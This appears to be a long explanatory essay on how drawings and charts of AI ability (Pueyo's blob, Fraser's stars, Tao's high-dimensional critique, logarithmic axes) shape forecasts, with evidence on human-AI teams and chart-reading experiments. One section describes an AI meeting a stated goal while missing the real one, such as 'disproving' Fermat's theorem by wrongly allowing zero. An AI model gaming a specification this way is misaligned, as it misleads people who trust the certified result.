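In the right-hand column, the AI is the circle. The human is an irregular shape that reaches barely halfway to the circle's edge in some directions and has one enormous spike for long-term memory. A reader who saw only this drawing might conclude that the AI is an all-rounder and people are erratic specialists.

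The AI is ahead on the same three tasks in both columns, so the two outlines cross between the same tasks whichever unit is used. But which outline looks smooth and which looks jagged depends entirely on the unit.

The choice of unit also affects how large the differences look. When the human is the unit, the AI's weaknesses have to fit between the centre and the circle, while its strengths can extend any distance beyond it. An AI five times as good as a person gets a spike that extends four units beyond the circle, but one a fifth as good gets a dent of only 0.8 units. Making the AI the unit reverses this, which is why the memory gap looks so small in one column and so large in the other. A logarithmic scale would draw the spike and the dent the same size.

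Dividing scores also requires more of the scale than ranking or subtracting them does, because a ratio is meaningful only if zero stands for no ability at all. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because Celsius is an interval scale whose zero is a convention. The zeros in the six-task example are conventions too. If a grader added 10 points to every score, the gaps between the AI and the human would stay the same, but the human would have 15 on each task and the AI would have 20, 19, 19, 14, 13 and 11. The AI's scores divided by the human's would then run from 0.73 to 1.33 instead of from 0.2 to 2, and the star would become a slightly dented circle even though the AI had not changed.

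Romero suggests, much as Lewis did with his bat scientist, that every creature's abilities look like a circle from its own point of view and like a strange star from an objective one. But an objective point of view would need its own unit, and Fraser's drawing of two stars does not show one. Since neither shape is a circle, distance must be relative to something other than the human or the AI. It could be relative to the best score anyone has achieved on each task or to a perfect score, and each would give the human star different spikes. The two-star drawing corrects the impression that people are good at everything, but distance from its centre means even less than in Pueyo's, where the circle at least marks the human level.

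Romero draws some practical conclusions from the two stars. Where they overlap, AI can do what people do and may replace them. Where only the AI star extends, AI can help people. Where only the human star extends, people have to supervise AI or supply what is missing. He thinks most real work so far mixes the last two cases. This reading doesn't need a unit, because it depends only on who is ahead at each task, and changing the unit doesn't affect that.

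### The forecasts in the drawings

Pueyo and Fraser could agree about every ability AI had in November 2025 and still disagree about what would happen next. In Pueyo's sequence, weak abilities grow along with strong ones until all of them are beyond human level. In Fraser's star, the strong abilities keep growing and the weak ones barely improve. The table applies both patterns to the six invented scores, on a scale extended past 10.

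| Task | Human | AI today | Later, if everything grows fivefold | Later, if only the strong abilities do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Coding | 5 | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| Factual recall | 5 | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| Running a shop | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Visual puzzles | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Long-term memory | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If every ability grows fivefold, the AI at least matches the human on every task, even though it is as uneven as before, with its best score still ten times its worst. If only the strong abilities grow, people keep their lead on three of the six tasks. The first three rows are identical in the two forecasts, so record scores in arithmetic or coding don't favor either one, and only scores on the weak abilities can distinguish them.

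Toner writes that the spikes in Mollick's frontier could become more pronounced, the whole line could move outwards evenly, or the hollows could fill in. She finds that many people expect the hollows to fill, often because they think AI will soon automate AI research and can then be set to work on its own weaknesses. Tegmark's flood has the same mechanism, and the tipping point comes when AI can design AI.

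Those who expect the gaps to last can point to several causes. Karpathy's account of training implies that abilities will lag where a computer cannot check the answers. Toner agrees and gives the example of business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether a plan was good. She adds that a programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model, but that much of what people know at work is not written down. A colleague of hers who manages research grants at Georgetown University has to deal with several awkward online systems and out-of-date guidance, and know whom to call when something goes wrong. Mollick singles out memory, because language models do not learn new tasks permanently as people do. He thinks this may be harder to solve than researchers expect.

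Romero follows the two stars further into the future than Fraser did and sees two possible endings. The AI's weakest abilities may never reach human level, perhaps because unreliability is inherent in the present kind of model. Or the centre of the AI's star may grow until it covers the whole human star, an ending Pueyo reaches in a different way. Developers change the AI's star every few months, while evolution changes the human star too slowly to matter. Romero expects full coverage to take years or even decades, if it happens at all.

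Mollick expects AI to improve in many sudden lurches, as gaps in its ability close. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical power, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole system. AI companies concentrate on such problems, and when they solve one, many tasks can move inside the frontier at once. Mollick's example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to write code to produce slides, and the slides were dull. That obstacle largely disappeared once a model could draw a whole slide as a picture with legible text. On a drawing, such a gap would stay open for years and then close almost overnight. Mollick notes that each lurch so far has left new edges where the work still needs people.

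## Tao's objection from high-dimensional geometry

Pueyo's blob and Fraser's stars lead to different forecasts, but both are flat, so they can show at most two dimensions of ability. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, thinks two are far too few. In a November 2025 post on Mastodon, he commented on Pueyo's drawing with an argument from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where shapes behave in ways that a drawing on paper doesn't suggest.

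### The post

Tao calls the drawing an improvement on one-dimensional stories in which AI moves along a line from sub-human to superhuman intelligence. He still considers it a significant oversimplification, because he thinks the space of cognitive tasks is "extremely high-dimensional".

He accepts that AI tools, with little supervision, now do better than human experts in many directions in this space. But he thinks such directions are still very sparse because of the "curse of dimensionality". Mathematicians use that phrase to mean that a space grows so quickly with each added dimension that a fixed number of samples soon covers almost none of it. He also objects to drawing human ability as a round shape, since people's abilities are spiky and diverse too.

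The rest of the post is about teams. In high dimensions, Tao writes, the greatest increase in volume often comes from combining smaller, spikier sets. A group of people, or people with a variety of AI tools, can therefore do much better on many tasks than any one of them alone. This works best if their strengths are "orthogonal", meaning that each is good at something the others are not. He adds that a bad combination may achieve the stated goal in name while causing several unwanted side effects.

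Tao gives no calculations or data. The worked numbers below illustrate the geometry and are not his.

### Why superhuman directions can be rare

Each ability can be treated as a dimension, and each task as a direction that points most strongly towards the abilities the task needs most. Suppose an AI is superhuman at one task and at every task within 30 degrees of it. The table shows what share of all directions that covers, and what share it would cover if the limit were 60 degrees.

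| Dimensions | Within 30 degrees | Within 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 5.9% |

In two dimensions, 30 degrees on either side makes 60 degrees out of 360. In three, the directions form a cap on a sphere, and the cap's share of the surface is (1 − cos 30°) / 2. In *d* dimensions the share is

∫ sin^(d−2) θ dθ from 0° to 30°, divided by the same integral from 0° to 180°.

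Within the cap, sin θ is at most 0.5, so each extra dimension at least halves the top integral, while the bottom one shrinks much more slowly.

In ten dimensions the share is about one direction in 3,500. An AI with 100 non-overlapping strengths of this kind would be superhuman in less than 3% of directions. Tao can therefore say both that AI beats experts in many directions and that those directions are sparse.

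But the sparseness may not last. Doubling the angle from 30 to 60 degrees doubles the share in two dimensions but multiplies it by about 200 in ten. An AI could therefore go from rarely superhuman to often superhuman quite quickly as its strengths extend to less similar tasks. The geometry gives no reason to expect either this change or continued sparseness.

The calculation also counts every direction as a task, but no task can need a negative amount of an ability such as arithmetic. In ten dimensions, excluding directions with negative amounts leaves only one in 1,024. An AI whose strength is a single ability is within 30 degrees of only 0.06% of the remaining directions, while an AI whose strength is an equal mix of all ten abilities is within 30 degrees of more than a fifth of them. The argument for sparseness is therefore much stronger for a specialist than for an all-rounder.

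### How people count tasks and dimensions

People also care more about some directions than others. Mathematics shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes Tier 4, the hardest regular level of the FrontierMath benchmark, for which He helped to write problems. The problems are at research level, but each must have a single exact number as its answer. The best models scored close to zero in April 2025 and about 90% by the summer of 2026. In May 2026 Epoch AI also gathered mathematicians to propose problems that nobody had solved. By the autumn, AI alone had solved five of the 49, and people working with AI another five.

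Tao gives a lower figure in Patel's 2026 interview, *Terence Tao*. AI's work on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős had made many headlines, but in systematic studies an AI tool succeeded on only 1% or 2% of those it tried. Companies could try a great many problems and announce the ones they solved. These tools were older than those of the summer, so the three figures are not a controlled comparison. Even so, AI's strengths will seem much more common in mathematics to somebody who counts well-defined questions with numerical answers than to somebody who counts open problems.

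Tao's post does not say what the many dimensions are, but his *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) comes closer to listing some. He argues that people who dispute whether AI can do research mathematics are disputing a family of claims, which share a template: *some* AI tools will, at *some* point, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, accomplish *some* tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality. Each *some* is a blank to fill in, and if each of the eight had only three possible entries, there would be 6,561 different claims. Several of the blanks, such as expense and supervision, describe the conditions of the test rather than the AI's abilities, but they still matter to anyone deciding how high to put a mark on a chart.

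A long list of abilities can also exaggerate the number of dimensions, because abilities that rise and fall together do not vary separately. Suppose *K* abilities all correlate with one another at *r*. A common measure of the effective number of dimensions, called the participation ratio, is then

K / (1 + (K − 1) × r²).

For 100 uncorrelated abilities, this gives 100. If every pair correlates at 0.3, it gives about 10, and at 0.5 it gives fewer than four. Adding more abilities hardly raises the result, since it can never exceed 1 / r².

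Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which would leave about two effective dimensions. A flat page may therefore be enough for comparing AI models. But weaknesses that all the models share don't show up in correlations between models, so this figure does not measure how many dimensions separate AI from people. Tao's objection is strongest against drawings that put AI and people on the same page, as Pueyo's does.

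Correlations between abilities also qualify the claim that people are spiky. The Algorithmic Bridge traces the habit of drawing human ability as a circle back to Spearman's general factor. The factor is real, but by Krakauer's figures it accounts for about half of the variation between people, so a person's abilities can still be very uneven.

### Needles and teams

Two crossed needles can illustrate Tao's claim about combinations. One needle represents a person with a single skill, and the other represents an AI with a different skill. Each needle is two units long and has no width, so neither has any area. If they cross at right angles at their midpoints, the smallest convex shape (one with no dents) that contains both is a square with the needles as its diagonals. The square has an area of 2, all of which comes from the combination.

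In *d* dimensions, *d* needles of length 2 at right angles span a volume of 2^d / d!, where d! is the product of the whole numbers up to *d*. The table compares this with the volume of a ball that reaches as far as the needles in every direction. The ball is like an all-rounder who matches each specialist at their own skill.

| Dimensions | Volume of the needles alone | Volume they span | Share of the ball |
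|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.33 | 32% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00028 | 0.01% |

So, as Tao says, the specialists combined always cover more than they do separately. But in ten dimensions, the ten specialists together still cover only about one ten-thousandth of what the all-rounder covers.

The share is so small because the convex shape contains only mixtures. The point halfway between the tips of two needles has half of each skill, as if the two specialists had to share one working day. If both can contribute at full strength, the team has all of both skills. The needles then span a larger square, with an area of 4. In *d* dimensions the volume is 2^d, which for ten specialists is 1,024 instead of 0.00028. Tao does not specify which kind of combination he means, though the gain depends enormously on how the team divides the work.

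The same point holds for the six invented scores, which use a more familiar scale. The AI averages 6.0 and the human 5. A team that gave every task to the better partner would score 10, 9, 9, 5, 5 and 5, an average of 7.2, while one that gave every task to the worse partner would average 3.8. If the team is equally likely to choose the better partner on every task, it has to do so more than 65% of the time to beat the AI working alone.

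### Evidence from human-AI teams

Real teams often fail that test. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked small samples themselves. People with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical team would do better than about 70% of people working alone.

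Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone. In those, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners. The same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in a 2024 review of mostly older kinds of AI.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" to mean that a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the two together do better than either alone. Tao's claim is about synergy, since he says a team can do better than any single human or AI tool. The evidence shows that AI usually augments people but does not usually produce synergy.

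Whether a human-AI team beats its better partner seems to depend on which partner is stronger. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that in the 2024 review, teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A likely explanation is that people who are better than the AI at a task can tell when to overrule it, while people who are worse overrule it at the wrong times.

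*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists several ways for this to go wrong. People may accept a bad recommendation because the system seems authoritative, or reject a good one because they don't understand it. They may also stop paying attention after a long run of accurate answers. The consultants who did worse on the brand case with GPT-4 may have had a problem like this.

Some of the newer evidence favours Tao. Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This arrangement is the closest to needles at right angles. When both partners answer the same question, they may have only a better and a worse opinion to combine. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for future trials.

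The FrontierMath open problems also offer some support. Their proposers and referees graded them in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Of the ten solved by the autumn, only one was in the top grade and one in the grade below. According to He, people working with AI solved both. Two problems are too few to establish a pattern, and AI might have solved them alone with enough attempts.

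### Meeting the stated goal at a cost

Tao's warning about bad combinations also has a geometric version. Suppose the stated goal points 30 degrees away from what people really want. A team that moves ten units towards the stated goal gets 8.7 units closer to the real one, but also moves five units sideways. At 60 degrees, it gets only five units closer and moves 8.7 sideways. A space with many dimensions has many sideways directions, and people may not be measuring any of them.

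*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. An AI that wrongly allowed zero could "disprove" the theorem with 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A computer would certify the argument because it would be a correct proof about the wrong statement. Klowden and Tao also worry about "odorless" proofs, which establish exactly the result requested but give readers much less insight than they expected.

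In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, based on a lecture at the July 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao applies the idea to mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to develop theories, train students and understand the world. These goals used to advance together, so the number of solved problems was a fair proxy for the rest. He expects that if AI companies pursue one goal too hard, the others will no longer advance with it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

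Tao illustrates the divergence with a flat diagram of his own, and notes in the caption that it "should be very much higher dimensional". He evidently accepts simple pictures, as long as the person drawing them explains what is missing.

The lecture breaks problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and eventually working it into the textbooks. AI has mainly sped up the first two. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao told the congress that mathematicians used to let their results speak for themselves. "This worked until we figured out a way to automate outcomes ..." he said.

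In September 2026 he and 24 other Fields medallists took this further in a declaration, which he published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They call solved problems a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and argue that AI companies' push to use them as a benchmark harms mathematics. The declaration is good evidence of what leading mathematicians value, but it does not measure how much understanding they have lost because of AI. The signatories also accept that AI could speed up genuine study.

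### Artificial general cleverness

A month after his comment on Pueyo's drawing, Tao proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for what AI has. He doubted that current tools could reach true artificial general intelligence, but thought that general cleverness was becoming a reality. He defines it as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. An AI may use chance, brute force or tricks from its training data, and it may often be wrong, but with strict checks to remove the failures it can still succeed at a growing range of tasks. Tao compares this to a magic trick, which can become less impressive once the audience learns how it works.

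Tao says that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people but much less so in AI. Someone who meets a clever person can reasonably expect other signs of intelligence. The same inference from a machine's performance, such as GPT-4's bar exam result, is much weaker.

Patel asked Tao what intelligence adds to cleverness. Tao described two mathematicians working on a problem that neither can solve at first. They try an idea, see how it fails, change it, and gradually learn what works. He compared AI tools to robots that can jump at a wall again and again but can't grab a handhold, stay there and pull others up. A new session also starts with no record of what the model did in the last one.

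The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* brought the term to a wider audience. Alberto Romero welcomed the term in The Algorithmic Bridge because he thinks people too easily assume that anything without human-style intelligence is useless.

The term is weak because it depends partly on how an AI finds an answer. A machine could prove every open conjecture and still count as merely clever, so better results alone could never disprove the label. Klowden and Tao recognise a version of this problem, much as Tegmark did with Go, and ask whether we would have to "move the goalposts" again if AI passed the remaining tests of understanding. The part about handholds is easier to test, because researchers can check whether a model builds on its own partial progress.

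### The Copernican view

Near the end of their March 2026 paper, Klowden and Tao imagine a time when AI matches or exceeds experts in every practical respect, and consider three ways people might respond. People might care only about whether the work meets its technical specification. They might insist that human thought has a special quality no machine can share, which would leave them defending an ever-shorter list of things AI can't do. Or they might let AI replace human thinking altogether. Klowden and Tao reject all three as extremes. They find some hope for a middle way in chess, which people still play and enjoy decades after computers became unbeatable.

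Klowden and Tao propose a "Copernican view" instead, which treats human intelligence as one kind among several, with its own strengths and weaknesses. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe, then learned that it was one planet among many. People still care about it more than about other planets. On this view, there is no reason to draw human intelligence as the circle and AI as the irregular shape.

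The Copernican view fits awkwardly with "artificial general cleverness". In December Tao declined to call current AI intelligent, but in March he and Klowden described AI as another "planet" of intelligence, in the same basic category as the human kind. The two positions are consistent if "intelligence" has a narrow sense in December and a broad one in March. Even so, calling AI clever instead of intelligent judges it by how people solve problems, which is close to the habit people would have to give up to adopt the Copernican view.

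*Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, by the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, gives a small example of how human and machine thinking differ. Venkatesh compares his own solution to a problem about whole numbers *a* and *b* with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. He looked at remainders after division by a prime number, a standard method that let him reuse familiar algebra. AlphaProof used remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime, so in effect it handled all the prime factors of ab + 1 at once, while Venkatesh took the primes one at a time. He suggests that mathematicians favour primes partly because they suit human memory and habits, and a machine has different limits. Both solutions were correct, so a chart of scores would put them at the same height.

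### Ladders among mathematicians

Other mathematicians still make one-dimensional comparisons. In July 2025 He was joking to audiences that AI was about as good as the twelve-year-old Tao, and that they should start to worry when it reached the sixteen-year-old. He now calls the joke outdated. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, who was involved in the work on the Navier–Stokes problem, called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote that remark in *After Math* and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) predicted that people would remember the November proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours.

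Tao had expected people to have a larger role. Earlier in the year he told Patel that fully autonomous attempts were not the right approach to such problems, and that one might be solved by "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools". The proof came from a mathematician working with AI. But Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month that Levent Alpöge, who guided Anthropic's Claude through the early work, said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

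It is also getting harder to say which parts of the work AI can't do. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, passed on an October report in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for choosing promising questions, providing key ideas and judging whether results are reliable. The claim about key ideas already looks doubtful. AI disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős in May, and according to He, it used methods from another part of mathematics that specialists in the problem did not usually use.

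AI is more likely to still trail mathematicians in choosing questions. To test this ability, He and his colleagues proposed the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human help, and the conjecture must be clearly stated and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Machine learning helped He and others find a pattern in data on elliptic curves that number theorists have since studied extensively, but it fails the test because people guided the search. In his November 2026 paper, He wrote that no major conjecture by an AI had yet passed.

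## What experiments show about how people read such pictures

Toner objects to what Aschenbrenner's straight line implies about the future, and Tao thinks a flat blob leaves out most of the variety in cognitive tasks. An experiment could test whether such pictures actually mislead readers, but nobody seems to have published one that randomly shows people different pictures of AI progress and then compares their beliefs.

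Two registered trials come close to testing how people read drawings of AI progress. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is about beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, but the team is keeping the design secret so that participants can't look it up. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people videos in which technology either replaces workers or makes them more productive. Those videos are about jobs, not about how capable AI is, and the registry lists no results yet. The evidence on ladders, curves and blobs is therefore indirect, coming from experiments with diagrams of other subjects and from experiments on AI that used text or test answers instead of drawings.

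### Evolution as a line or as branches

The drawing most similar to the AI ladder shows evolution as a line of species leading up to humans. Biologists know that species branch off from common ancestors, so researchers can check whether the conclusions readers draw from the picture are correct. They can't yet do this for forecasts about AI.

In one experiment, 108 college students answered questions about the evolution of horses and of humans' relatives. Some used a biology textbook's diagram, parts of which ran in a straight line. Others used a cladogram, a branching diagram that shows which species share the most recent ancestors. Students with the textbook diagram were more likely to say that a new species formed when an old one gradually turned into it, which is a common misconception.

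Even a branching diagram can mislead if it has a long line running through it. Vanderbilt University's *Tree Thinking* summarises research by Laura Novick and Kefyn Catley on two ways to draw the same cladogram, a diagram of evolutionary relationships. One is a tree made of right angles. The other, which researchers call a "ladder", has shorter lines coming off a long diagonal, though it branches just as much as the tree. Students found the ladder harder because people see an unbroken line as a single object, while different stretches of the diagonal stand for different ancestors. In one test, students who knew little biology correctly redrew only 33% of ladders as trees, compared with 70% of diagrams made of nested circles. Biologists writing in a professional journal used the tree 83% of the time, but the ladder was slightly more common in high-school and college textbooks.

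Bostrom's railway also puts mouse, chimpanzee and human on one unbroken line, so readers may come to think of AI as passing through each stage in turn. Bostrom intends that reading, though, while the students had misread their diagrams. The experiments also don't show whether people treat the distances between the stops as measurements, and that question matters most for the prediction that AI will go quickly from dull to brilliant.

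### Linear and logarithmic axes

In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see the national Covid-19 death toll on either a linear or a logarithmic axis (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. *The public doesn’t understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, by the same team, reports that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, the team's regression results work out at 92% correct for the linear group and 10% for the logarithmic group.

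The logarithmic axis led most people to the wrong answer rather than just confusing them, since guesses between the two periods would be right about half the time. On such an axis, the curve flattens as soon as the percentage growth slows, even if each week still adds more deaths than the last. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

Readers could easily make the same mistake with METR's plot of time horizons. On its logarithmic axis, the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks about twice as tall as the rise from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, but the later rise added more than four times as many hours.

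Romano and colleagues found much less evidence that the axis changed people's attitudes. In a simple comparison, the linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, though the difference could be due to chance. The groups gave similar answers about closing businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks, and paying a tax to supply masks. Clear differences on these questions appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well each person had understood the graph. That adjustment is risky because the graph affected understanding. The minority who understood the logarithmic version were probably more numerate than the majority who understood the linear one, so comparing them undoes the benefit of random assignment.

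Two weeks earlier, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, had shown 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. All three groups gave similar answers about whether they supported staying at home and when they expected people to return to work. Because this study came before the one by Romano's team, took place in another country and did not test whether people understood the charts, it was not a failed replication. More than half of the respondents already gave the stay-at-home policy the highest rating, and many had probably seen plenty of similar charts, so one more was unlikely to change their minds. Ryan and Evers ran a third experiment a week after Romano's team, and report in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* that people with logarithmic graphs made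 worse predictions, thought Covid-19 less dangerous and were less willing to support policies against it. The effects were smaller among educated people but did not disappear.

Readers do better with logarithmic axes when they have to continue a trend. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several invented outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. On linear axes people guessed far too low, especially when the axis ran up to 10,000 and squashed the early part of the curve. On logarithmic axes they were close to the right answer for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, and the range of the axis made no difference. The general public might do worse, though, because the volunteers were recruited through social media and had logarithmic scales explained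 to them beforehand.

A likely reason for the better forecasts is that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people, who extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

Romano's respondents also forecast the number of deaths by the following week, and the logarithmic group did worse. It predicted about 71,000 on average and the linear group about 63,000, when the true figure was 54,256. But the real epidemic was slowing, while Hutzler's outbreaks were still growing fast. A reader of the team's blog post also objected that all the questions were about changes over about a week, and the researchers agreed that other questions might favour the logarithmic version. METR's choice of axis therefore probably helps people continue the trend but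 makes it harder to see how many hours each new model adds. It could also make them too confident that the line will stay straight.

### Expecting too little growth

People underestimated exponential growth long before Covid-19. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series that grew as

y = e^(bx)

where x counts the steps and b sets the speed of growth. A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, reports that people's answers fitted

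y = α e^(βbx)

with α close to 1 and β typically below 0.2. They did expect the series to grow exponentially, but at no more than about a fifth of the true rate. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow 32-fold in just under three years. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect them only to double. As the title indicates, showing people more data points did not improve their forecasts, so adding more models to a chart may not help much either.

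*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors when they saw a decreasing series instead of an increasing one, whether in numbers or in graphs. A chart of the falling cost of some fixed AI task might therefore give readers a better sense of how fast AI is progressing than a rising curve.

People also judge exponential growth more accurately from doubling times than from growth rates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, some people were told that infections were growing by 26% a day, and others that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. Both groups then answered a question whose correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. When growth was slower, 65% of people given the growth rate got the answer badly wrong, compared with 41% of those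 given the doubling time. METR is therefore right to summarise its trend as a doubling time, though many readers will still underestimate the growth it implies.

Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner applied this research to AI in two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, people underestimated future AI, and also rejected unwelcome consequences of growth rates they had predicted themselves. The article doesn't give the size of either effect. It also inadvertently shows how hard exponentials are, by quoting Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

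In 2018 Ha-Kyung Kong and colleagues found that slanted titles could lead people to take opposite messages from the same chart, though the titles did not significantly change their attitudes. A title such as "AI overtakes humans" might similarly affect how people read benchmark curves. People who choose AI models for their work may be harder to sway. Practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) were more likely to use a low benchmark score to reject a model than a high one to adopt it, because the tests often differed from the work they had in mind.

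### What people infer from an AI's mistakes

People may also have a ladder in mind before they see any drawing. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI as they would a person, assuming that it has one level of ability and that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Epoch AI's index also assumes a single ability, but Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from AI results, while people judge difficulty from their own experience.

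Someone who thinks this way will react much more strongly to a failure on an easy task than on a hard one. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak AI would fail 12% of easy tasks and 98% of hard ones, while a strong AI would fail 2% and 88%. After one failure on an easy task, the chance that the AI is strong drops from 50% to 2 / (12 + 2), or 14%. After one failure on a hard task, it is still 88 / (98 + 88), or 47%. This reasoning is sound when judging people, but it goes wrong for an AI if different tasks are difficult for it.

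Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. They asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict a person's. The first group expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are hard for people, though this effect was about half as strong as in the second group's predictions for a person. The first group also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem, and gained more after it solved a hard one.

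The habit can lead people to give AI the wrong jobs. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, each participant had to assign ten problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would produce an average of 14.4 right answers, while giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2. When the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner, 34% of participants gave it everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". The two groups had just 59 and 58 members, and the mistake lost an average of only 1.2 right answers out of 20, but it is the mistake one would expect from people who think in terms of a ladder. They concluded that an AI that was better at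 hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

Real users reacted in a similar way. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents failed answers from a parenting chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than a recommendation for baby food. Among parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less understandable ones.

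A newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), complicates this. In it, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a questionnaire, though, mistakes on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than mistakes on hard ones.

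Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an uneven tool if they can see where it fails. Calculators are far more uneven than chatbots, yet people rely on them. Participants saw all ten results, roughly in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, so the pattern was fairly easy to notice. This explanation is encouraging for anyone who draws AI as a blob or a star to show where it is weak, but it is still a guess, because the experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn.

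People don't generalise from one result to every subject. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a language model's answers. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary, people used a model's answers in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, for example, but not in literature. Their predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models. Most people's mental picture may therefore be closer to several short ladders than to one long one.

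### Dates and wording

A picture that changes how soon people expect human-level AI may not change what they want done about it. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Three randomly chosen groups each read that experts expected human-level AI by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth read no date. People who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policies such as retraining or limits on automation barely changed.

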